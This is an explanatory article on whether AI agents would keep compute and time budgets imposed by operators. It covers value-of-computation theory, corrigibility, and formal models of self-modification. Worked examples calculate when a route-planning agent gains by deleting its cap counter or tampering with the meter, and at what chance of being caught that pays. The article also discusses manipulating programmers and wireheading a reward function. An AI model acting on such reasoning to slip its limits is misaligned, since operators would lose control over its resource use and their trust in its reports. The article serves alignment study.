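# Reflective stability of compute and time budgets imposed from outside

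## What a budget is and what it means for an agent to keep it

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and choosing takes computation. A budget is a limit on the computation, money, time or tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) that the agent may use on a task. Someone other than the agent usually sets the limit, such as the company that pays for the hardware. An externally imposed budget is reflectively stable if the agent would leave it in place even when it could rewrite its own code, design its successors or pass work to other systems. Whether an agent would do so is a question from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the theory behind it is older and concerns how a reasoner with limited time should spend that time.

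In practice, a budget often consists of several numbers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) sets a basic allowance of 131,072 tokens for a mathematics or programming problem and 393,216 for a longer agent task, and separately caps model calls, tool calls and clock time. A cap on clock time is a deadline, a time by which the work must end. All of these numbers are maximums, so a run may stop early and leave tokens unused. It therefore matters when an agent would stop if nobody forced it to.

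### Thinking as a series of steps that cost something

Suppose an agent must choose among several actions and is unsure how good each one is. Before it acts, it can simulate an option or look one move deeper into a game. Each such step shifts its estimates a little and uses up some time or money, so the agent must repeatedly decide whether to take another step or act on its best estimate so far. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 to control chess programs this way. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later built a general theory on the idea.

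Its central quantity is the value of computation: the expected improvement in the final decision from one more step of thinking, less the cost of that step. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it in a form close to this:

VOC(c, b) = E[ max EU(a | b′) − max EU(a | b) ] − cost(c)

Here b stands for the agent's present beliefs, c for a possible computation, and b′ for the beliefs the agent would hold after running c. EU(a | b) is the expected utility of action a, or how good the agent expects its result to be. Each "max" selects the best action under the beliefs in question, and E averages over the ways the computation might turn out. If no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. A computation that could not change which action looks best has no benefit, however much the agent would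 learn from it, so its value is minus its cost.

The rule goes wrong if the agent looks only one step ahead. A single simulation may be too weak to change which option looks best, even when five together would, so an agent that values each step in isolation tends to stop too early, as Hay and colleagues note. Russell and Wefald's definition, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates, therefore counts the benefit of taking a step and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) still uses this approach, treating planning by simulation as one case of a general problem of this kind.

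Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps such an agent takes is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per step. If perfect knowledge would improve the decision by 100 points and each step subtracts half a point, the agent takes no more than 200 steps on average. A single run can take longer. In one of their examples, the evidence can keep returning to an even balance, so a run can go on for any length of time, though long runs are exponentially unlikely. Anyone who wants a firm limit has to add one, an option Hay and colleagues mention in passing as an "external constraint" in the form of a deadline or budget.

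### A route planner with a cap of 20 units

Take an agent that plans delivery routes. With n units of computation it produces a plan worth, on average,

V(n) = 100(1 − 2^(−n/10))

points, where 100 is the worth of a perfect plan. Every ten units halve the remaining distance to 100, so that 10, 20, 30 and 40 units give 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75 points. The agent's operator caps it at 20 units and gets plans worth 75.

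Anytime algorithms are programs that can give an answer whenever they are interrupted, and a better one the longer they run. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways of controlling them. The exact formula for V(n) is invented, but evidence supports its flattening shape. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agent systems on fourteen open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. Every system kept finding better solutions as its budget grew, but at a diminishing rate. At the largest budgets, further tokens in the same session brought less improvement than fresh, independent attempts would have.

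Real curves can also fall. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two reasoning models rose quickly over the first tokens, then fell after about 12,000; on easy problems it peaked at around 1,500. Liu and colleagues probably saw no such fall because they scored the best solution so far, which cannot get worse, whereas the reasoning models were scored on their final answers. A route planner can calculate the length of each plan and keep the shortest, so a curve that never falls describes it well enough.

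Whether the cap of 20 makes any difference depends on how many points the planner loses for each unit it uses. Suppose the planner works in blocks of ten units and loses half a point per unit, or 5 points per block. Going from 20 units to 30 adds 12.5 points, going on to 40 adds 6.25, and going on to 50 adds only 3.125, so the planner would choose to stop at 40. The cap is then binding, because it stops the planner sooner. If the planner lost 2 points per unit, it would stop at 20 anyway and the cap would have no effect. If it lost nothing, it would never have a reason to stop, because every further unit adds a little. The amount that one extra unit would add under a binding cap is the cap's shadow price.

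### Three places for a cap

Some deadlines are part of the task. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of a mail-sorting machine that jams, and so fails at its task, if it doesn't route each letter before the next one arrives. They observe that such deadlines are "mainly realized as constraints on the utility function". In their simplest case, an action is worth the same at any time up to the deadline, and nothing the agent does afterwards counts.

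The operator's cap on the route planner is different. Using 30 units produces a better plan than using 20, and the vans leave at the same hour either way. The operator may have good reasons to stop at 20 (the electricity bill, other jobs in the queue, wanting to look at the plan before the machine continues), but the planner's objective need not include any of them. The operator therefore has to choose where to impose the cap.

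The budget can go into the objective as either a condition or a penalty. With a condition, the planner scores V(n) if it uses 20 units or fewer and zero if it uses more. With a penalty, it scores V(n) minus an amount for each unit. De Sabbata and colleagues trained small language models with a penalty. Their reward was the amount by which a chain of reasoning raised the log-probability of the right answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. The models used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than under an established training method, generally with higher accuracy. A penalty doesn't cap use, though. The operator can choose one that makes the planner stop at 20 units on this curve, but the same planner would use more on a harder routing problem.

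The cap can also be in the agent's code but not in its objective. For example, the planner's search loop might contain a counter that ends the search after 20 units and returns the best plan so far. The objective is still V(n) alone, so deleting the counter would improve the planner's results by that measure.

Or a separate system can count the units and stop the planner. For a language model, that system is usually the harness, the software that runs the model's actions and tracks its resource use. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, describes one limit that an outside system enforces and one that is advisory. The enforced limit, max_tokens, cuts off the model's output. For the advisory limit, the server shows the model a running countdown so that it can pace itself and finish properly, but the model may overrun if interrupting what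 it is doing would be worse than completing it. Because max_tokens covers a single request and a task can run over many, a developer who wants a hard ceiling on the whole task has to count tokens across requests.

The countdown is information for the model, and it limits the model only to the extent that training has inclined the model to act on it. It therefore does not fit neatly into any of the three places.

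### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

An agent that can change itself might remove a cap from some of these places more readily than from others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied two terms for the subject. Both concern which successors an agent would approve. A successor is a later version of the agent or a new agent that it builds, and the agent would approve a successor if its own way of making decisions would let it choose that successor. A property is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it would approve a successor that also has it, and reflectively stable if an agent that has it would approve only successors that also have it.

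The standard example, from Arbital's *Reflective stability* (Arbital was an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment), is the satisficer, an agent content with any result above some threshold. A satisficer would approve another satisficer as its successor, since that successor should also clear the threshold. But it might equally approve a maximizer, an agent that always goes for the highest expected result, for the same reason. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. By contrast, an agent that values only paperclips builds only agents with the same value. That value is reflectively stable, which shows that a stable property need not be a good one.

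Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that if a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is often the easiest way to reach its threshold. A reader illustrated this with a game show. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 or goes on to a round where the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too little. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and can expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she meets her target only if she rewrites herself before the toss. Armstrong later wrote in *not all non maximisers become maximisers* that satisficers are not reflectively consistent in some situations.

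The two views are compatible because they describe different thresholds. For example, if the route planner is a satisficer with a threshold of 70, it could approve either a successor capped at 20 units, which would deliver 75, or one free to use 40 units, which would deliver 93.75. Its cap is therefore consistent but not stable. With a threshold of 80, the capped successor would fall short, so the cap would be neither consistent nor stable.

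One reader of Armstrong's first post objected that it leaves the threshold outside the agent's utility function, where the agent would treat it as "an unnecessary imposition" and drop it if it could. The reader compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who cares only about money, lives under the law, and can switch the law off whenever he likes. Putting the threshold inside the utility function, so that 9 paperclips and 10 count the same, would remove the reason to become a maximizer, the reader argued. Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that they otherwise differed only in wording. The distinction still matters to the operator of a route planner, who has to decide whether the cap goes inside or outside the utility function.

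### What keeping the budget means in each place

A planner with the budget in its objective keeps the budget by giving every successor the same penalty or condition, counted in the same way. It has reason to do so because, as *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains, an agent that maximizes some utility function can expect more of what it values if its future self maximizes that function too. For the same reason, a planner whose objective treats 20 units as the right number has grounds to resist an operator who wants to change it to 30.

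When the limit is in the code, the planner keeps the budget if it would copy the counter into every successor, even though V(n) gives it no reason to. Whether any agent would do this is a question for formal models of self-modification, such as Yudkowsky's in *Tiling agents theory*, the study of agents that build successors very like themselves.

An enforced budget is a property of the harness, not the agent. The harness stops a planner of any design at 20 units, but it does not limit a successor that runs somewhere else. Only the planner's conduct towards the harness can be consistent or stable. Keeping an enforced budget therefore means leaving the enforcement alone and building only successors that do the same. Demski adds in *Understanding Trust* that an agent can get rid of a safeguard through "manipulative influence over humans" as well as by changing code. Keeping the budget therefore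 also means not manipulating the operator, though the agent may honestly ask for more units.

The nearest worked-out model is corrigibility, the property of an agent that cooperates with outside correction. Soares and colleagues list four conditions, and each has a counterpart for the route planner. The planner accepts the stop at 20 units. It does not deceive the operator about how much it has used. If the meter breaks, the planner repairs it or at least tells someone. And it does not set up a second planner where the meter cannot count it. Arbital's *Corrigibility* extends the last condition to an agent that offloads part of its thinking to external systems, but leaves repairs out of the basic definition because people might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own off-switch. If the meter fails by itself and the planner runs on to 40 units without telling anyone, it has arguably done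 nothing wrong under Arbital's weaker definition, but it has failed to keep its budget under the conditions Soares and colleagues list.

A planner that cannot reach its meter will stop at 20 units every time, whatever it would do with access. Soares and colleagues think it is unwise to depend on this lack of access and build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". They looked for a utility function that would give an agent no incentive to interfere with a shutdown button, and found none that met all their conditions. A more recent proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs goals under which an agent does best by allowing overrides and has reason not to deliberately modify itself. The evidence so far comes from small grid worlds and from language models given such goals in their prompts.

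## What an agent gains from a larger budget

If the route planner could change its cap of 20 units, it would gain between 0 and 25 points, depending on how many points it loses for using computation. These figures come from a standard calculation in economics, and the basic argument that outside budgets are unstable depends on the same calculation.

### The shadow price of 20 units

The cap gives the planner a problem of constrained optimization: it has to find the best result it can reach without crossing a limit. If each unit costs c points and the cap is B units, the planner has to

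maximize V(n) − cn, subject to n ≤ B.

A common way to solve such problems replaces the limit with a charge. Imagine that the operator abolished the cap and instead charged the planner λ points per unit on top of c. Some value of λ would make the planner stop at exactly B units of its own accord. That value is the Lagrange multiplier. Since a planner stops when the next unit brings in only what it costs,

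λ = V′(B) − c,

where V′(B) is the rate at which plans are still improving at the cap. If the formula gives a negative number, the planner would have stopped before B anyway, and λ is zero. The multiplier is also the cap's shadow price.

At 20 units the plans are improving by 1.73 points per unit. The table below gives the results for several costs, calculated for a planner that can stop after any amount of computation. The stopping points therefore differ a little from those for a planner that works in blocks of ten units.

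| Cost per unit | Where the planner would stop | Shadow price at 20 units | Gain from lifting the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1.73 | up to 25 |
| 0.5 | 37.9 units | 1.23 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 27.9 units | 0.73 | 2.6 |
| 1.73 | 20 units | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 17.9 units | 0 | 0 |

In the row for a cost of one point, the planner without a cap stops at 27.9 units with a plan worth 85.6, which leaves 57.6 after costs. With the cap, it stops at 20 units with a plan worth 75, which leaves 55. Removing the cap gains 2.6 points. This is less than half the product of the shadow price and the 7.9 extra units, because each extra unit adds less than the one before.

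Whenever a slightly larger budget would help an agent do better at its objective, an agent that represents both the cap and a way to change it has some reason to change it. That reason may be weak, as when the gain is 2.6 points on top of 55, and the agent may have other reasons to leave the cap alone.

The planner's own stopping point, by contrast, is reflectively stable, at least while the successor faces the same deduction per unit and the same sort of job. With a deduction of one point per unit, a successor that stopped at 20 would score 55 and one that stopped at 40 would score 53.75. The score peaks at about 27.9, so the planner would approve only successors that stop there. A cap of 20 matches this stopping point only if the deduction happens to be 1.73 points per unit, or if the operator has arranged for the two to match.

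A cap that has no effect is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. At two points per unit, the planner stops at 17.9 units, before reaching its cap, and a successor without the cap would do the same. The planner could approve a successor with or without the cap, because removing it brings neither gain nor loss. That can change with the next job. If a perfect plan is worth 200 points instead of 100, the same planner would run to 27.9 units if uncapped, and removing the cap would be worth 5.3 points.

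*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this mismatch in operating systems, which allot memory and processor time to a program without regard to the program's purpose. An agent might reasonably use more of these resources for a high-value goal.

An agent can gain from moving resources between tasks even if its total budget is fixed. Suppose the planner has two jobs, one worth 100 points and one worth 200, with a separate cap of 20 units on each and no other penalty for computation. It gets 75 + 150 = 225 points. If it could move five units from the smaller job to the larger, it would get 229.3 points from the same 40 units. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro calls the general rule the "resource balance principle", which is that an agent does best when another unit of resources would add the same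 amount wherever the agent used it. An operator who sets separate caps for separate tasks has probably not balanced them this way, so the agent has a reason to reallocate its budget as well as to enlarge it.

### Computing power as one resource among others

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro listed acquiring resources among the "drives" he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot built to win chess games. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and nothing in its goal rules out breaking into other people's computers to get it.

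The argument shows that more computation is useful for almost any goal, but not how useful. For the route planner, extra computation soon adds very little. If an operator raised the cap to 60 units, any further increase could add at most 1.6 points, and a fairly small drawback or risk would cancel that gain. Omohundro also expects agents to make better use of the resources they have, which can somewhat reduce the incentive to raise a cap. If the planner found an algorithm that halved the remaining distance to a perfect plan every 8 units instead of every 10, it would get 82.3 points from the same 20 units, and the shadow price would drop from 1.73 to 1.53.

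Chess differs from route planning because the robot has opponents. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran a simple experiment on this, which he describes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Two programs repeatedly played matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. Each program kept a lookup table of its opponent's habits, and the tables grew with wins and shrank with losses. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the table space and the other never recovered. In a contest like that, the flattening curve V(n) is a poor guide, since an early advantage in computation can lead to a larger one. (A player who chooses heads or tails at random still wins half the games, however big the opponent's table.)

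*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a formal version of Omohundro's argument. Its agent acts in a world of separate regions and can take resources from one region for use in the others. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region and can extract resources there without any lasting loss, at least one of its best strategies includes extracting them. If those resources make a strictly better result possible elsewhere, all of its best strategies include extracting them. If the agent does care about the region, the improvement elsewhere has to exceed the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

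The difference between "at least one" and "all" is the same as the difference between a cap that has no effect and one that binds. But the theorems do not cover computing budgets, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that always finds its best strategy and so has no use for more thinking. They note this and leave incentives to acquire computing power to a future model of agents with limited reasoning.

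### Hibbard's self-modelling agents

Hibbard addresses limited reasoning. He remarked in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent may modify its implementation to increase its computing resources, and he gave the argument for this in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014).

Hibbard starts with an agent that learns a model of the world from its past observations and evaluates each possible action by looking ahead through everything that might follow. The computation needed to find the best model grows exponentially with the length of the agent's history, and looking ahead also takes a lot of computation, so any real agent has to approximate both. Better approximations would lead to better choices. Hibbard therefore concludes that an agent which models the consequences of its own limits will act to increase its computing resources.

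Hibbard's book has a companion result for agents without such limits. An agent never changes itself if it has enough resources to calculate everything exactly, the environment can affect it only through its observations, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Its present way of choosing already picks the best action at every step, so no replacement could score higher. In Hibbard's framework, then, an agent can gain from changing itself because its resources are limited.

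Hibbard himself raises a difficulty, though. To know what a larger budget is worth, the agent seems to need the results of computations that exceed its current budget. With 20 units, it cannot run a 30-unit search to see how good the resulting plan is, and the world keeps changing while it simulates a faster version of itself.

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn from its record. For each past action, taken at step i, it calculates how well things have gone from then until the present step t:

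value(i) = [ Σ γ^(j−i) u(h_j) ] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)), summing over j from i to t.

Here u(h_j) is the utility of the history up to step j, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later results less weight. The division puts short and long stretches of history on the same scale. The agent adds these values to its observations, learns a model that predicts them from its actions, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. If it has bought memory or processors before and better results followed, the model can learn this without simulating a larger agent. Hibbard argues that this is not circular because the agent only ever learns approximate models of the world and of itself.

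Chess offers evidence that the gain from a larger budget can be predicted. Diogo Ferreira showed in 2013 that a chess program's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, depends in a fairly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches, so one can estimate how well a deeper-searching program would play before anyone builds it. In *Self modeling and motivated value selection*, a 2015 email exchange with Hibbard, a correspondent likewise argues that a model far too small to simulate the real world might still predict how the agent's score would change if it bought more hardware.

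The route planner could do this with very little data. Suppose its log contains runs of 5, 10, 15 and 20 units, with plans that scored 29.3, 50, 64.6 and 75 points. The distance to a perfect plan shrinks by the same proportion every five units, so the planner can correctly predict 87.5 points at 30 units, though it has never run for that long. It couldn't do this if every run in the log had used exactly 20 units, because there would be no trend to extend. A trend can also mislead. On shorter runs, the reasoning models whose accuracy fell after about 12,000 tokens would have looked as if they needed more tokens.

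### From a reason to an action

An agent can act on a positive shadow price only if the cap binds, the agent knows about the cap, and some action available to the agent would change it. That action has to bring in more than it uses up. The agent also has to spend part of its budget considering whether to take it.

Whether a cap matters to an agent depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the planner that loses two points for each unit it uses faces jobs worth 100 points nine times in ten and 200 points otherwise. The cap has no effect on most jobs, but lifting it would gain the planner about 530 points over a thousand jobs, and it may need to lift the cap only once. An agent whose objective ends with the current job would count only the gain on that job, which is usually zero.

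An agent that is unaware of its cap has no reason to look for a way to raise it. It runs its ordinary search, which either finishes in time or gets cut off. If the search fails too often, the operator will be tempted to raise the limit, since the alternative is to pay for a more efficient program that may not work. The operator has the authority to raise it, but a string of harmless failures is not good evidence that a larger budget would be harmless too. An agent that is aware of its cap could try to raise it without the operator, if the cap leaves it enough computation to find a way.

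Relying much on an agent's unawareness of its budget would be a mistake, because the agent may need to know very little to seek a larger one. Hibbard's self-modelling agent can learn to favour certain actions because they came before better results in its record, even without a concept of a budget.

An agent has no way to change some limits. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Longer planning would improve the decision, but the rover can't delay the storm. A faster processor could still help by letting it plan more before the storm arrives, so a deadline that nobody can move may make extra computing speed valuable instead. Omohundro is confident that a capable agent will find some way round man-made limits. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that such an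 agent would treat barriers to changing its code as "problems to solve", perhaps by building other agents to do what it could not. His argument is about very capable systems and has little bearing on a route planner whose only actions are to extend a route or submit it.

Using the lever also carries the risk of being caught. Suppose the planner scores zero if the operator notices the tampering and shuts it down. If computation carries no penalty, an attempt raises the planner's expected score as long as the chance of being caught is below 25 percent. If each unit of computation takes one point off the score, a successful attempt gains only 2.6 points, and a 5 percent chance of being caught is enough to make the attempt lower the expected score.

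Searching for a lever uses units that the planner could spend on planning. If the search takes 2 of its 20 units and finds nothing, the planner produces a plan worth 71.3 instead of 75. Success is worth so much that, if using computation doesn't reduce the score, the search is worthwhile with at least a 13 percent chance of success. If each unit used takes one point off the score, the chance would have to be about 85 percent. These figures are for a single job, and an agent that could use the result of one search on many jobs would accept a much lower chance of success.

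### Deciding how long to think about thinking

The planner would need to estimate those odds before using the two units, and the estimate also takes computation. Reasoning about which reasoning to do is called metareasoning, and it leads to a regress. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) begins with a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage about someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under standard decision theory, that person should act on everything that follows from what they know, so they should compute the digit even if doing so takes more effort than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox".

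In an example from Lipman, an agent can take $100 for certain or a gamble that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent could test whether the number is prime, but it may not know which method is quickest. It could first buy a book of algorithms, but then it has to decide whether the book is worth the money. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, numbers these levels of decision. For the route planner, D0 would be the choice of a route, D1 would add the choice of how to search and for how long, and D2 would add the choice of how to make the D1 choice. Looking for a way to lift the cap is another option, and the agent again has to decide how much thought to give it.

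Solving the higher levels properly tends to take too much computation. Lin proves that for a broad class of planning problems, the best possible metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. It still takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem, and the method used in the proof may solve the original problem on the way. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves hardness results for simpler cases, such as dividing limited deliberation among several possible actions.

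Lipman answers that the regress does end, in a mathematical sense. If one keeps adding levels of options for resolving the agent's uncertainty, past every finite level if necessary, eventually the next level adds nothing new. The agent then takes whichever option it perceives as best. Lipman notes that the theorist, not the agent, goes through this sequence. Thorstad objects that the effort needed to solve each level grows quickly while the benefit soon shrinks, and he thinks the limit of the whole series has little to do with any problem that a limited agent faces. He also doesn't think it helps to settle for a choice that is good enough, because the agent still has to decide what counts as good enough.

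He proposes instead to judge actions and deliberation separately. An action is rational if it is the best one available, and a way of deliberating is rational if it is the best one after accounting for the time and compute it uses. On this view, a planner might be right not to use any of its budget considering whether to lift its cap, even though lifting the cap would have been the better action.

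In practice, designers cut the regress short. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), which calls the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem", accepts that the highest level of reasoning will be less than optimal. Designers can also fix the agent's choices in advance. In one test problem from *Learning to select computations*, the agent has to predict which of two outcomes will occur, and at each point it can only gather one more piece of evidence, for a penalty, or stop and answer. An agent with only these options never considers a larger budget, because that isn't one of them.

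Lin's shortcut is to look only one step ahead. This tends to stop an agent too early, but his agents repeat the calculation at every step, and they performed well in his experiments. The same shortcut could keep the planner from ever looking for a lever. If finding one takes two units and the first reveals nothing, the planner counts only the 1.8 points of planning it would lose by spending the first unit on the search. A planner that has learned from its log that larger budgets go with better plans avoids this problem because it can put a value on a larger budget from the outset. If requesting one is among its actions, it can do so without searching.

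## Self-modification and limits in the agent's own code

Suppose the route planner's cap is a counter in its search loop but is not part of its objective. Yudkowsky's argument in Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* applies to any agent whose code contains a step like this. One of his examples is an agent that wants only to make paperclips and has a shutdown procedure in its code. Once the agent understands that it has code, and that the code affects how many paperclips it makes, it will prefer that the procedure never run. This preference does not have to be added, because it arises from running the same code that contains the procedure, so Yudkowsky calls that code "reflectively inconsistent".

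A counter that ends a search is milder than a shutdown, but the planner still does worse by its own measure whenever the counter cuts a search short. The counter may be at risk even if the agent doesn't understand its own code. Arbital notes that a system optimizing for some result can also optimize an internal property that helps produce it, without modelling the connection. A process that kept whichever version of the planner found the best routes could therefore favour versions with a looser counter. An agent without direct access to its code might still get it changed by breaking into the platform it runs on, operating a programming console through a robot, or manipulating its programmers.

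### Actions that choose the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a formal model of agents that can rewrite themselves. In the usual model, an agent acts at each step t and then receives an observation. Its policy is the rule that maps everything that has happened so far to the next action. Everitt and colleagues give each action a second part:

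a_t = (w_t, π_{t+1})

Here w_t is what the agent does in the world, and π_{t+1} is the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that does not modify itself picks the policy it already has. In a second version of the model, the action sets the agent's next utility function, u_{t+1}, and the agent then follows a policy that is best for that function. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate the agent's powers by letting it make any such change at any step. If an agent with these options makes no harmful change, an agent with fewer options should be no more dangerous.

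Whether an agent uses this power depends on how it values the future. It might score future events with its present utility function or with the one it will have by then. It might also predict its later actions from its present policy or from the policy it is about to adopt. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that predicts later actions | Attitude to rewriting itself |
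|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes |

They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. The hedonistic agent submits the command and then has no reason to play well. It can now expect 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent could get (γ again gives later results less weight).

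The ignorant agent predicts its future as if its present policy would stay the same whatever it did. It therefore values an action the same whether or not the action includes a rewrite, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that a future self with a constant utility function would play worse chess. It judges that future by its present utility function, so it does not issue the command to rewrite itself.

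In symbols, the realistic agent values an action a after a history h at

Q_t(h, a) = E[ u_t(h_t) + γ u_t(h_{t+1}) + γ² u_t(h_{t+2}) + … ].

The terms h_t, h_{t+1} and so on are the history as it grows. The average E takes each later action from whichever policy is in force at that point, but the utility function is u_t throughout. The main theorem concerns an agent whose first policy, π₁, maximizes this value. For every later step t, and whatever the agent has observed,

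Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where h is the history up to step t. Whatever policy the agent has given itself by then, the action that policy picks is worth as much, by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have picked.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers adopting a policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so that policy is worth strictly less than the original. An agent that is still choosing optimally will therefore not adopt it.

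Hibbard's earlier result for agents with unlimited resources required that they change themselves only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their agents can break ties in any way and still do no harm. But their theorem covers only changes agents make to themselves. The chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened.

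### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem protects the agent's goal but doesn't apply to a compute cap. A policy in this model is a function from histories to actions, and the agent gets the output instantly, however hard it would be to calculate. An agent whose first policy is optimal already submits perfect routes, so it has nothing to gain from more computation and no cap could constrain it.

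The route planner with a counter doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise. Its policy yields plans worth 75 points, while a policy that searches for 30 units yields 87.5 if computation doesn't reduce the score. A planner that can choose the second policy will do so if it values the future realistically. The chess agent keeps its goal, and the planner deletes its counter, because each choice leads to better results by the agent's present utility function.

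Everitt and colleagues describe a close parallel in exploration. Designers often make a learning agent try actions that look inferior so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. This typically lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. As with the counter, the designers build exploration into the agent's behaviour without making it part of the goal.

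The model also doesn't naturally account for how much computation an agent uses. Two programs that always choose the same actions count as the same policy, even if one takes a thousand times as long. Everitt and colleagues give as a reason not to penalize all self-modification that some rewrites might shorten computation without changing behaviour. But their utility functions depend only on the agent's actions in the world and its observations. Such a function could include a charge of one point per unit of computation only if the planner observed the amount used, for example by reading a meter.

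A model that covered caps would have to treat computation as something that happens in the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) does this with a framework in which the environment performs all the agent's computations. A cap would then be part of the environment, and the agent's actions might change it.

### Agents that choose slightly wrong

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model of Everitt and colleagues but drops the assumption that the agent is perfect. One imperfect agent is the ε-optimizer, whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected discounted utility. Others choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or a discount factor that gives the future too little weight.

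They found that an ε-optimizer's errors can grow through self-modification. After t steps, it may be losing as much as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

of the value still available to it. The first term grows exponentially, and the second is everything the agent could possibly get. This is a worst case, but Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to it.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a perfect run is worth 10. If the agent tolerates a loss of ε = 0.1, or one percent of that value, it may adopt a policy that behaves perfectly for 44 steps and earns nothing afterward, because discounting shrinks the loss to 0.097 as seen from the start. With γ = 0.99 and the same one-percent tolerance, the collapse can come after about 460 steps. Tětek and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter to anyone who really cares only about discounted utility, but it matters a great deal to designers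 who added the discount factor just to make planning easier.

Errors of knowledge don't build up like this. If the utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long the agent runs. If beliefs are off by at most ε, the bound is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, these bounds are 0.2 and 1.65 out of a possible 10. The loss from discounting too steeply also has a fixed bound. All of these agents still choose perfectly given their own utility function, beliefs and discount factor, so they never adopt a successor that they would judge to be worse.

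A planner that runs out of search time makes errors of choice, so it resembles the ε-optimizer. This complicates the case for removing its cap, because although more computation would probably reduce its errors, it has to decide on the rewrite while it is still limited, and a bad rewrite could remove its goal along with the cap. An agent that knew how unreliable its choices were might be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues leave that question open, noting that in their model an agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. They also assume that no human operator corrects the agent, so their bounds don't describe a planner whose operator reviews each rewrite.

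### How much risk the rewrite can bear

A rewrite that might go wrong is the same kind of gamble as tampering that the operator might notice. If each unit of computation takes one point off the score, the planner nets 55 points per job with the counter and about 57.64 without it. Let p be the chance that the edit ruins the planner, so that it scores zero from then on. The edit raises the expected score only if

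(1 − p) × 57.64 > 55,

which means that p has to be below about 4.6 percent. If each unit takes off only half a point, the limit is about 12 percent.

The number of jobs ahead makes no difference to these figures as long as both the edit and any damage are permanent, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow together. A backup changes this. If someone restores the old code after one failed job, the planner loses only that job, and over N jobs the edit is worthwhile when

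p < 2.64N / (2.64N + 55).

The limit rises to 32 percent for ten jobs and 83 percent for a hundred. Backups are ordinary good practice, but here they also make it much less risky for the planner to experiment with its own limits.

The planner also has to estimate p and can get it wrong. If it puts the risk at 3 percent when it is really 6 percent, it goes ahead and lowers its expected score by only 0.8 points. But out of a hundred planners making this mistake, about 94 would gain a little and six would be ruined. The exponential bound of Tětek and colleagues is also an average, and the loss in a particular run can be far larger.

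### Proving that a successor is sound

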